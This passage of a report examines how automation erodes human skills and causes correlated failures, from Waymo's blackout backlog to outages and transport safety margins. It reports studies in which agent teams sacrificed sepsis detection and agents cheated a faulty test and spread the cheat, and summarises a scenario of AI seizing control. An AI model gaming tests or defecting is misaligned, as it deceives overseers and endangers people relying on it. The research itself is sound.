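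The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it and had time to readjust. Pedersen and colleagues suggested that the loss may be temporary. If so, doctors at a hospital that gives up its AI could recover, but doctors facing an outage would have no time to readjust. They would be in much the same position as the Polish doctors on a day without AI.

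Even a real loss of six points wouldn't necessarily make the AI a bad choice. Budzyń and colleagues cited a combined analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If a hospital gained 8.1 points with the AI on and lost 6 with it off, it would find fewer adenomas overall only if the AI were off for more than 57% of examinations. The true gain may be smaller, since doctors in the trials' comparison groups may also have been searching less carefully than they did before AI.

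### Training that might prevent the loss

Researchers know much less about how to prevent this kind of loss than about what causes it. Scientific American quoted Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, as saying that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". Warning people about AI errors doesn't seem to be enough. Sánchez described a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice.

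Learning with AI from the start may do no harm. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, 2025) reported that doctors whose early training included AI performed better in later colonoscopies. The study looked back at only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the result.

There is better evidence that brief practice can help people notice rare things. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers short bursts of practice with common targets and feedback on each answer. The volunteers then missed fewer targets when targets became rare again. Airports use a related method, adding fake images of weapons to screeners' X-rays. The county could likewise mix invented AI errors into its call-takers' work. This would help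 them notice errors like the invented ones, but they would still need drills and manual procedures to work a whole evening without the software.

### The San Francisco blackout

Human backup can fail when there are too few people, even if they are well trained. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes asked a person at a remote center to confirm it was safe to go, and waited for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog.

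Waymo (2026) stated in a filing to the California regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble with the dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during those eleven hours, though dark signals didn't cause all of them. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reported at least 63 manual retrievals.

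According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also represented the city's police, fire and emergency departments, one stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of the call time on hold, including during one call that lasted 53 minutes. The hotline was the fallback for cars that remote staff hadn't moved, but it had a backlog too.

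The city identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It cautioned that it can't use its records to separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout. The filing mentions no injuries from the delays, but a 40-minute wait for an ambulance could kill someone.

Some experts at first suspected that the cars had lost their cellular connection, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. Waymo later attributed the delays to the number of requests. The San Francisco cars could mostly still drive, unlike a robotaxi fleet in Wuhan, China, that stopped all at once. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert quoted by Fortune (2025), called the event an "operational management failure" and didn't think the cars' own software had failed.

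Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution when its fleet was small, and the rule had worked in smaller outages. Every added car used up some of the remote staff's spare time, so the company's margin could shrink even without layoffs. By February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026).

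### How a small backlog becomes a standstill

An invented example shows why the operators could cope for hours and then fall so far behind. It can't use real request rates because all seven self-driving companies that Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators* refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis and 8 remote operators, and each request takes an operator 30 seconds. The operators can handle 16 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help about once every two hours. That produces roughly 8 requests a minute, so the operators are busy about half the time, and a car usually gets an answer at once.

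Now the power fails, and each car asks once for every five minutes of driving. If all 1,000 cars were moving, they would make 200 requests a minute. The operators can clear only 16, so cars stop faster than the operators can release them. A stopped car makes no new requests, and the system therefore settles where the moving cars make exactly 16 requests a minute:

(cars moving) / 5 = 16, so 80 cars are moving

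The other 920 cars stand still. The operators release 16 a minute, so each car waits nearly an hour (920/16 minutes) before driving for another five minutes.

If the blackout reaches every car at once, half the fleet stops within about four minutes, before a manager could call in extra staff. A gradual increase in requests is dangerous because the service looks normal until the operators run out of spare time. In this example, they can keep up until each car needs help about once an hour, only twice the ordinary rate. Beyond that point, the line of waiting cars grows rapidly. San Francisco's cars likewise had little trouble in the afternoon, but there was a serious backlog by the evening.

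Loss of skill would worsen the shortage. If operators who rarely see a dark intersection take a minute instead of 30 seconds to answer each request, they clear 8 requests a minute, only 40 cars are moving, and the wait rises to two hours.

The example is harsher than the real event in some respects, because it puts the whole fleet in the blackout and makes each operator responsible for 125 cars, but it is too mild in others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking one another. An operator might then release a car that still can't move because the one in front is also waiting for an operator. Smith speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

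Better sorting would let the 8 operators in the example answer the car in front of the ambulance first, which might matter more than the average wait. They still couldn't handle more than 16 requests a minute.

### Asking less often

The company in the example could hire more operators or change the software so that the cars send fewer requests. The wait in the table includes the time an operator takes to answer.

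| A moving car asks once every | Operators | Cars moving | Cars standing still | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours (ordinary day) | 8 | 996 | 4 | 30 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 8 | 80 | 920 | 58 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 50 | 500 | 500 | 5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 100 | about 910 | about 90 | 30 seconds |
| 50 minutes | 8 | 800 | 200 | 12.5 minutes |
| 100 minutes | 8 | 995 | 5 | 30 seconds |

Keeping half the fleet moving takes 50 operators, because 500 moving cars make 100 requests a minute and each operator can handle two. With 100 operators, about 910 cars keep moving, but on an ordinary day roughly 96 of those operators would be idle. Hiring more would hardly help, because a car that stops for 30 seconds after every five minutes of driving spends one-eleventh of its time stopped, however many operators are available.

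If the cars ask for help a twentieth as often, the original 8 operators can keep 995 of them moving. The change keeps working as the fleet grows, whereas adding operators instead would mean tripling their number if the fleet tripled. A car that doesn't need to ask can also keep going when the phone network is down.

A company needs fewer operators if its cities share them. If 70 operators normally served several cities and all switched to this one, they would keep 700 of its cars moving. But this works only if the other cities need almost no help at the time, and a regional storm or earthquake could leave them needing help too.

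Waymo mainly chose to reduce the number of requests its cars send. Its filing describes a system for marking a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information and reduces their requests about dark signals. The company also added an alert for sudden increases in those requests, which could have prompted it to act before the backlog had lasted nearly an hour. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo described further changes, including more training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

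Removing the questions may make the cars less safe. A person who confirms that an intersection is clear may occasionally prevent a crash, which is why Waymo had added the check. How much safety is lost depends on how often operators stop the cars from making a dangerous crossing. Operators also make mistakes. Markey's report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it wrong information.

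Outside experts wanted more than a software update. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for rules that guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure. Koopman wanted regulators to demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor, asked for a remote workforce that could expand in an emergency. Such a reserve would help when cars face a problem that no update has covered, but the added workers would need to be trained already and able to start within minutes.

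Smith raised the separate problem of where the cars wait. A car that pauses in a traffic lane has not reached a safe state, because it can block an ambulance or cause a crash. If 500 of the cars in the example could park off the road without help, the operators would still keep only 80 moving, but the number stopped in the street would fall from 920 to 420. Getting cars off the street took time in San Francisco, where the city received the most reports of robotaxi incidents between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

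Telling the cars about a blackout doesn't prepare them for all the other problems that could make them stop. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco traffic on July 4, 2026, after a fireworks show, and that several ran out of charge. A shortage of remote operators isn't known to have contributed. According to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026), the company paused its service again in November after several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

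## How one fault stops many systems at once

A county that doubts its four call-takers could handle an outage might buy a second AI dispatcher as a backup. If each system fails once in 1,000 demands, and the two fail independently, both will fail at the same time once in a million demands. But two dispatchers that use the same phone network or language model can stop together. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several components that people had counted as separate.

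### The beta-factor model

The reliability engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simple way to account for shared faults in the 1970s. Let p be the probability that one system fails when needed, and let β be the share of its failures that disable the other system too. Then

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared faults, and the second covers two separate faults that happen to coincide. When p is 1 in 1,000, the results are:

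| Share of failures that are shared (β) | Chance that both fail | Compared with independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 11 times |
| 5% | 1 in 19,600 | 51 times |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 | 201 times |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times |

Even with β at 5%, the backup makes total failure about twenty times rarer than with one system, so it is well worth having. Adding a third system with the same shared faults only lowers the chance of total failure from 1 in 19,600 to 1 in 20,000. Reducing β to 1% would help far more.

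Multiplying the systems' failure probabilities becomes more misleading as the AI improves. If β, the share of each system's failures that come from a common cause, is 5%, two systems that each fail once in 10 demands fail together only 1.4 times as often as independent systems would. If each fails once in 100,000 demands, they fail together about 5,000 times as often.

Vendors may also find it easier to fix the faults that affect only their own product. If they make those faults ten times rarer but leave the shared ones alone, each dispatcher fails about a seventh as often as before, but the chance that both fail is still about 1 in 20,000. A county looking at either dispatcher's record would see a great improvement and might cut more staff, even though the total outage those staff were there to handle is about as likely as before.

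Estimating β is the hard part. For industrial equipment, engineers commonly use values between 1% and 10%, based on plant records and checklists. There doesn't seem to be an accepted value for a pair of AI systems.

### Programs written separately

Having different people build the two systems seems likely to reduce β. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, for a simplified missile-defense system that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million random inputs.

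Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as we would expect if the programs failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. The average pair of programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, while the average program failed on about 700, so β was roughly 2%.

Even this low β removed most of the expected benefit. Three programs deciding by majority vote failed about 19 times less often than a single program, compared with about 650 times less often if their failures had been independent.

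Some programmers had made the same mistake. Others had made different mistakes that showed up on the same difficult inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained why this should happen in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on a given input. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that two separately written versions both fail is

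(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard enough that a tenth of programmers get them wrong, and nobody fails on the rest. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. Even if the programmers have never met, two programs fail together once in 10,000 inputs, a hundred times as often as multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

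The calculation also suggests a remedy. Littlewood and Miller (1989) showed in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* that two programs built by different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, provided the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. A county could pair its AI dispatcher with a fixed rule that sends an ambulance whenever a caller reports that someone isn't breathing. The rule would work poorly by itself, but it wouldn't misjudge a call because of an unusual accent or a bad model update.

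### Many customers of one model

Sharing a model among many customers can make their systems fail at the same time, but it doesn't by itself change the average number of failures. Suppose 100 counties each lose their AI dispatcher on one day in 10,000. If the systems are unrelated, an outage hits one county about every 100 days. A single shared system would instead fail in all 100 counties together about once in 27 years, which adds up to the same number of county outages in the long run.

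The harm is the same only if the counties don't need each other. If a county loses 1 unit when it fails alone, because its neighbors answer its calls, but 50 when they are down too, the shared system has fifty times the expected loss. Spare staff in the next county can't help much when the same fault stops their dispatcher.

A shared system may still be the better choice. Its vendor sees errors from all 100 counties and can fix each one everywhere, so the system may fail less often than 100 small systems maintained by 100 small teams. In this example, it would have to fail less than a fiftieth as often to be the better choice. That is hard to achieve, but the factor of fifty is invented, and in many uses the customers hardly depend on each other.

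Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) found a different harm in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, which arises even when nothing breaks. In their model, two firms hire from the same group of candidates. Each ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a slightly more accurate algorithm available to both. Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, the firm that chooses second has to take the runner-up from a ranking whose errors have already affected the first choice, whereas its own evaluator would have judged the candidates independently. The two firms together can end up with worse employees than if the algorithm didn't exist.

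This can happen when the algorithm is only a little better than people, but a large enough advantage in accuracy outweighs the effect. Emergency centers also don't compete for callers, so the result doesn't apply to them directly. The incentive still does. Each county reasonably picks the most accurate dispatcher it can get, and none has a reason to account for the diversity the whole region loses.

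Buying models from different companies may preserve less diversity than it appears to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

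Part of this agreement may be harmless. If the answer key is wrong, two good models that both answer correctly will be marked as making the same error, and faulty questions account for a larger share of a model's apparent mistakes as it improves. The 60% also describes only cases in which both models were wrong, so it is not an estimate of β. The county would need to know how often both models are wrong.

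The figure does matter if the county runs two models on every call and sends disagreements to a person. This catches every case in which only one model is wrong. But if emergency calls resembled the test questions, it would miss 60% of the cases in which both models are wrong. Using one model to grade another has a similar weakness. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reported in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that mistakes were becoming more similar as models improved.

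### AI agents that check each other

An organization that has let its human reviewers go may hope to replace them with more AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager and eight programmers all ran on the same Anthropic model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

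The budget covered treatment for at most 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 had sepsis, so the agents could not both stay within budget and catch every case. The experiment measured which goal they gave up. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models.

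Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. An agent working on one module might never run the finished program, and if it noticed that patients were going untreated, it might treat that as somebody else's job. Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

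Better models may have a larger gap only on this task, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another. The basic team also divided the work among its members, so it was not designed as nine independent checks. The versions with reviewers are closer to redundancy, and they are the reason to doubt that more copies of a model add much protection.

Agents can also pick up bad behavior from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave about 20,000 agents programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code failed this test, so the only way to pass was to cheat by writing code for that test alone, which the instructions forbade. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Among agents that could see their teammates' earlier submissions, 94% cheated after a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4%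 of those that had seen only honest work.

An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, an excellent result by the usual measure. But the rejected code stayed in the team's record, and 59 of 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbors, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

In the beta-factor model, β is a fixed property of the design. These agents had the same weights and instructions whether they worked alone or together, but they were far more likely to fail together once they could read each other's work. Testing each agent separately would have given a badly wrong estimate of that likelihood. Hiding earlier submissions from the agents should reduce the copying, but it would also hide useful work.

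The spread also had limits. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked well if the cheat hadn't already been accepted. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so a mixed team might have had at least one member that raised the alarm. But which model resists may depend on the setting. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5. All these tasks were programming problems with one bad test, and it isn't known how often a first cheat appears in ordinary work.

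### Three AI services down at once

On the morning of September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. Errors at Anthropic began at about 6:23 a.m. Pacific time and Grok's trouble at 6:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that a routing error affected ChatGPT from about 7:43 to 8:17, and that Anthropic's problem ended by 9:16. A company that used one of the three and kept another as a backup could have lost both for roughly half an hour.

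Nobody has confirmed a common cause. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, acknowledged an outage at its computing center in Memphis and apologized to the "compute partners" affected. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem without naming a supplier. CircleID noted that the big cloud companies had reported no major incident at the time. Some users also had trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google didn't acknowledge an outage.

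The three outages could have been a coincidence. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, observed that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down together. How unusual depends on what counts as an outage. If each service had trouble 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three would overlap for about half a minute a year. If counting minor incidents raises that to 5%, they would overlap for more than an hour a year, and a morning like this one wouldn't be surprising. Engineers' changes and heavy customer traffic also tend to fall in the same working hours, which makes overlaps more likely even without shared equipment.

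Services can also fail together because customers move between them. Suppose three equal providers each run at 70% of capacity. If one stops and its customers split evenly between the other two, each faces 105% of its capacity. There is no evidence that this happened on September 3, but the same kind of overload could make a shared backup plan fail when many companies use it at once, even if it worked when each company tested it alone. For two providers to absorb the third's customers, all three would have to run below two-thirds of capacity, and efficiency programs try to cut that kind of spare capacity.

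Robotaxis in the same fleet have much more in common than rival AI companies do. On March 31, 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, operated by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan. If each car independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping on a given day, about one car in a fleet of 1,000 would stop each day, and 100 would essentially never stop on the same day. A stoppage of that size therefore points to a shared cause, such as software or a remote service.

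### The ground stop of November 2026

The nationwide ground stop of November 13, 2026, is a clear recent case of a fault spreading through a shared network. A contractor, L3Harris, was replacing copper lines with fiber at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights* (Bohrer and D'Innocenzio, 2026) quotes Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy as saying that the network then received more than 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. Radio frequencies became unstable at as many as 17 of the 22 regional centers that control high-altitude flights.

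The new routers kept working, but according to Duffy, the flood overwhelmed older routers dating from around 2001 (Burke, *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation*, 2026). HPE, which makes the new routers, replied that its equipment had worked as configured. On December 1, L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between the routers, made worse by the recent change from copper to fiber (102.5 The Bone, *Routers' 'incompatibility' was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says*, 2026). So the fault may have been in the combination rather than in any one device.

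The replacement was also routine. L3Harris had already converted more than 70% of the planned connections, and the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) called such replacements "ordinary course-of-business stuff". The many earlier successes had given little indication of how much disruption one faulty replacement could cause.

The same network carries voice, radar, weather and flight data, according to Airways' *Explained*, so a single flood could disturb several services that controllers check against one another. Roda adds in *When nobody checks the work* that the FAA's backup communications also run on this network. If so, β was close to 1 for any fault in the network itself, however many separate radios and radar feeds were connected to it. By contrast, a fault in September stayed local to Newark, where railroad workers cut a backup fiber line and the airport briefly lost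 radar communications, which led the FAA to cancel hundreds of flights.

This was a failure of network equipment, but it is relevant to AI because the backup was shared. The FAA had expanded SMART, an AI system for planning air traffic, nationwide three days earlier, but Roda reports that officials did not link the outage to it. A day before the ground stop, Microsoft's office services had also failed worldwide for about a day. Microsoft's early explanation was that an upgrade had introduced a fault that stayed dormant until a later change exposed it. A dormant fault is particularly dangerous in a backup because every copy can contain it and still look healthy.

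The aircraft already in the air landed safely partly because the network never failed completely, and the FAA still had some radar and communications. The FAA also halted departures as a precaution, so the number of planes in the air fell as flights landed. An emergency center cannot reduce its workload this way because it cannot stop new calls from coming in.

Aircraft also have protections that don't depend on the ground network. Pilots can talk to nearby planes directly by radio, equipment on board shows them other aircraft, and a tower can signal with colored lights if its radio fails. John Hansman, an aeronautics professor at MIT, told Bohrer and D'Innocenzio that these backups are enough to fly safely as long as controllers can still reach the planes by radio. The event didn't test the loss of that radio contact, but it does show that a shared fault can affect most of a country's control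 centers without causing a crash if the last few protections are separate from it.

### From disruption to catastrophe

Some AI safety researchers think a shared failure could eventually be catastrophic for civilization. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a "correlated automation failure" from which humanity can't recover. In this scenario, people have handed most important work to AI systems, and training has given some of them a drive to gain influence. These systems behave well while good behavior is rewarded. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few systems to fail. Their failures push others into conditions they weren't trained for, and more fail. Some stop cooperating because they now have more to gain from seizing control than from obeying.

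The argument holds only if automated systems fail together, one failure causes the next, and people cannot restore essential services without the systems that failed. Christiano's version also requires AI systems that have aims in conflict with ours and recognize when defecting would serve those aims. Without this last condition, a correlated failure could still kill many people, but it would be an accident, and no AI system would be working to prevent repairs.

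Recorded outages support the first premise. In the ground stop, and probably in Wuhan, systems failed together because of something they shared. The evidence for the second premise is weaker. In San Francisco, a power failure stalled robotaxis, which then delayed an ambulance and a fire crew. Vaid's agents spread cheating through a network, but it didn't carry over to the next problem. Both chains were short and stopped well before reaching most of the services a city needs.

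Past outages differ most from the scenario in how systems recovered. The September outages and the ground stop ended within hours, and Microsoft's outage ended in about a day. Engineers had working tools to find the fault, and their power, water and food supplies were unaffected. These outages are therefore poor evidence about recovery when those tools and supplies fail too. Dependence on AI is also still growing, and the record can't include an unrecoverable failure of civilization because nobody would be left to compile it in the usual way.

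Two older failures unrelated to AI show how recovery can become harder. In October 2021, a faulty command disconnected Facebook's data centers for about six hours. Its engineers reported that the outage also broke many of the internal tools they would normally have used to fix it. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers had to be repaired by hand, and some airlines canceled flights for days. An organization that uses AI agents to diagnose and repair its AI systems could lose its repair tools and need manual repairs at the same time, with fewer people who know how to do them.

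Duration matters because harm can rise suddenly once stocks run out. Suppose the AI that orders insulin fails at every wholesaler in a country for three days. If pharmacies hold five days' supply, the failure is an expensive nuisance. If they hold only one day's supply because ordering has been so reliable, patients go without insulin for two days, and some may die. When one wholesaler fails, a pharmacy that runs out can borrow from another pharmacy. When they all fail, each pharmacy has only its own stock, so patients depend on the reserves that had seemed most wasteful because every pharmacy kept its own.

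Later versions of Christiano's worry rely less on a single collapse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could gradually lose control of the economy and the state as AI takes over the work that gave them influence, even if no AI seeks power and every system keeps running. Outage records are nearly irrelevant to that argument. They also provide no evidence about the part of Christiano's argument that concerns hostile AI, because a system that behaved well until it could take control would have a perfect record until then.

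The accidental version is easier to investigate because an organization can find out how long it takes to restart essential work with every AI system switched off, including those that help with repairs. If a water utility could restart in a day and had three days of treated water in storage, even a worldwide AI outage would probably be only a disruption. If restarting took a week, the same outage could become a catastrophe even though no AI intended harm.

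## What road, rail and air transport show about cutting margins

Transport engineers can state a margin in meters, seconds or engines, so they can calculate what a cut gains on an ordinary day and how much worse it makes a failure. They also have decades of experience with such cuts. Some proposed cuts look bad after a simple calculation, while others have worked for a long time, including one that lets twin-engine airliners fly three hours from the nearest airport.

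### Following distance

Suppose every car on a highway is 5 meters long and travels at 30 meters per second, or about 67 miles per hour. With a 2-second gap, each car takes up 65 meters of road, and one lane carries about 1,660 cars an hour. Automated cars that kept a half-second gap would take up 20 meters each, and the same lane would carry 5,400 an hour.

Now the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², and the one behind brakes just as hard but reacts one second late. During that second the gap shrinks by 4 meters, and the follower ends up 8 m/s faster than the leader, a difference that remains while both cars brake. By the time both have stopped, the gap has shrunk by 30 meters, the distance the follower covered before it started braking. The wide gap of 60 meters leaves 30 to spare, but with the narrow gap of 15 meters, the cars collide about 2.4 seconds after the leader starts braking, at a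 closing speed of 8 m/s.

If the brakes are equally good, the follower avoids a collision whenever its reaction time is shorter than the gap in seconds. A computer that reacts in a tenth of a second is therefore safe at half a second, without the 2-second gap that human drivers need. But the 2-second gap also protects against faults unrelated to reaction time. If worn tires limit the follower's braking to 6 m/s², it needs about 22 meters more than the leader to stop, even with a computer's reaction time, which is well within the 2-second gap but more than the half-second gap.

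The table adds two other gaps and a worse event, in which the leader hits something and stops instantly. In both cases the follower takes one second to react, then brakes at 8 m/s².

| Gap | Cars per lane per hour | Leader brakes hard | Leader stops dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 meters | 1,180 | No collision | Just stops in time |
| 60 meters (2 seconds) | 1,660 | No collision | Collision at 20 m/s |
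| 15 meters (half a second) | 5,400 | Collision at 8 m/s | Collision at 30 m/s |
| 1 meter | 18,000 | Collision at 4 m/s | Collision at 30 m/s |

A smaller gap doesn't always make a crash worse. Cars a meter apart touch before they can build up much difference in speed, which is one argument for very tight convoys. The argument fails if the lead car stops dead, and in that case even the 2-second gap gives only partial protection. Drivers accept that risk because cars seldom stop dead and because the safer gap would cut the road's capacity by more than a quarter.

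### Junctions without traffic lights

Automated cars could also save time by crossing junctions without stopping. Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles*, studied a design in which each car radios ahead for a reservation. A computer at the junction divides the pavement into tiles, simulates the car's path, and grants the reservation only if no other car has booked a tile on that path for the same moment. Cars then cross at speed and miss each other narrowly. Their own sensors would register these near misses as imminent crashes, so the cars ignore other vehicles inside the junction. The design saves time by reducing the space between cars and removing each car's independent check for collisions.

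Dresner and Stone then made one simulated car stop abruptly in the junction and counted the cars that crashed over the next minute, including the one that stopped.

| Average number of cars crashed | 3 lanes each way | 6 lanes each way |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 27.9 | 90.9 |
| Safeguards on, but no car receives the warning | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Safeguards on, and every car receives the warning | 1.4 | 1.8 |

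After a crash, the junction computer stopped granting reservations and broadcast a warning that made cars use their sensors again. Refusing new reservations provided most of the protection, because cars without one had to stay out. Dresner and Stone decided against ordering every car to stop, since some that would have cleared the junction would then become obstacles. Neither safeguard reduces the junction's capacity on an ordinary day.

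They argued that such junctions would be much safer than today's. A report they cited attributed more than 95% of accidents to driver error. If automation prevented all of those, and each remaining accident involved 3.2 cars instead of one, the number of crashed cars would fall by more than 80%. Without the safeguards, accidents at the six-lane junction would be twenty times rarer, but the number of crashed cars would be about 4.5 times as high as today, the same bad trade as in the imaginary county's deep cuts.

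The favorable result depends on generous assumptions, including that the automated drivers make no mistakes and that the junction computer is notified of a crash immediately. Dresner and Stone tested only a car that stops dead, and acknowledged that a full analysis would need to include other failures, such as a stuck accelerator. They also did not test a junction computer that keeps granting conflicting reservations, which would be especially dangerous because the cars no longer check for themselves.

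### The railway stopping rule

Railways have traditionally kept each train far enough back to stop safely even if the train ahead halts instantly, a possibility that highway drivers ignore. This distance, called the absolute braking distance, can reach 4 to 5 kilometers at 300 km/h. Newer signaling tracks the rear of the train ahead continuously instead of dividing the line into fixed blocks, but it keeps the same rule. It adds little capacity on high-speed lines because most of the gap between trains is braking distance.

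Researchers have proposed virtual coupling, which would abandon the rule. Trains would send each other radio signals when they brake and travel as a convoy. The following train would keep only a relative braking distance, which is the difference between the two trains' braking distances plus a safety margin.

A 200-meter train that brakes at 0.75 m/s² needs about 4.6 kilometers to stop from 300 km/h. Such trains could pass a given point every 58 seconds under the traditional rule, or every 8 seconds with a gap of 500 meters. On a real line, stations and junctions would make both intervals much longer. But if one train stopped instantly, a train 500 meters behind it would still be traveling at about 280 km/h when it hit, even if it began braking at once.

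Supporters of virtual coupling reply that trains don't stop instantly, which is nearly always true, but a derailed train can stop in much less distance than its brakes would need. In 1998 a German high-speed train derailed at Eschede and struck a road bridge, killing 101 people. If the front train in the example took 300 meters to stop, the second would still hit it at about 270 km/h.

It may be fairer to compare a convoy with one long train. Railways already couple two trains together, and nobody requires the rear half to be able to stop if the front half hits a bridge. A convoy of two trains would put roughly the same number of people at risk from a single derailment. Virtual coupling adds dependence on the radio link and on each train braking as the other expects, because a gap of 500 meters is long enough for a large difference in speed to develop.

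The capacity gain is also smaller at junctions. If two trains in a convoy take different branches, the track switch has to move and lock between them. Until it locks, the second train must be able to stop before reaching it, so the convoy has to spread out. *Modelling and analysis of Virtual Coupling with dynamic safety margin* (Quaglietta, Spartalis and colleagues, 2022) proposed a margin that changes with current risks instead of a fixed one. The idea is still at the design stage. *VCTS use case definition and operational concept analysis* (2026), from Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, deals with operating concepts and cybersecurity threats.

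Capacity figures don't capture one advantage of the traditional rule. It protects the following train no matter how often the train ahead stops dead, so nobody has to estimate how often that happens. A railway that adopts virtual coupling needs that estimate, but these stops are so rare that its own records will provide little evidence.

### Two engines over the ocean

Aviation regulators faced a similar choice and accepted a smaller safety margin. American rules used to keep two-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, measured at their speed on one engine, so that if one engine failed, the plane could land before the other failed too. On ocean routes, this forced airlines to take detours or use planes with three or four engines.

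The FAA raised the limit on diversion time in steps, according to its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007). It allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, up to 120 minutes in 1985 and up to 180 in 1988. In 2000 it allowed 207 minutes in the North Pacific when conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute route, and the 2007 rule made longer diversions possible.

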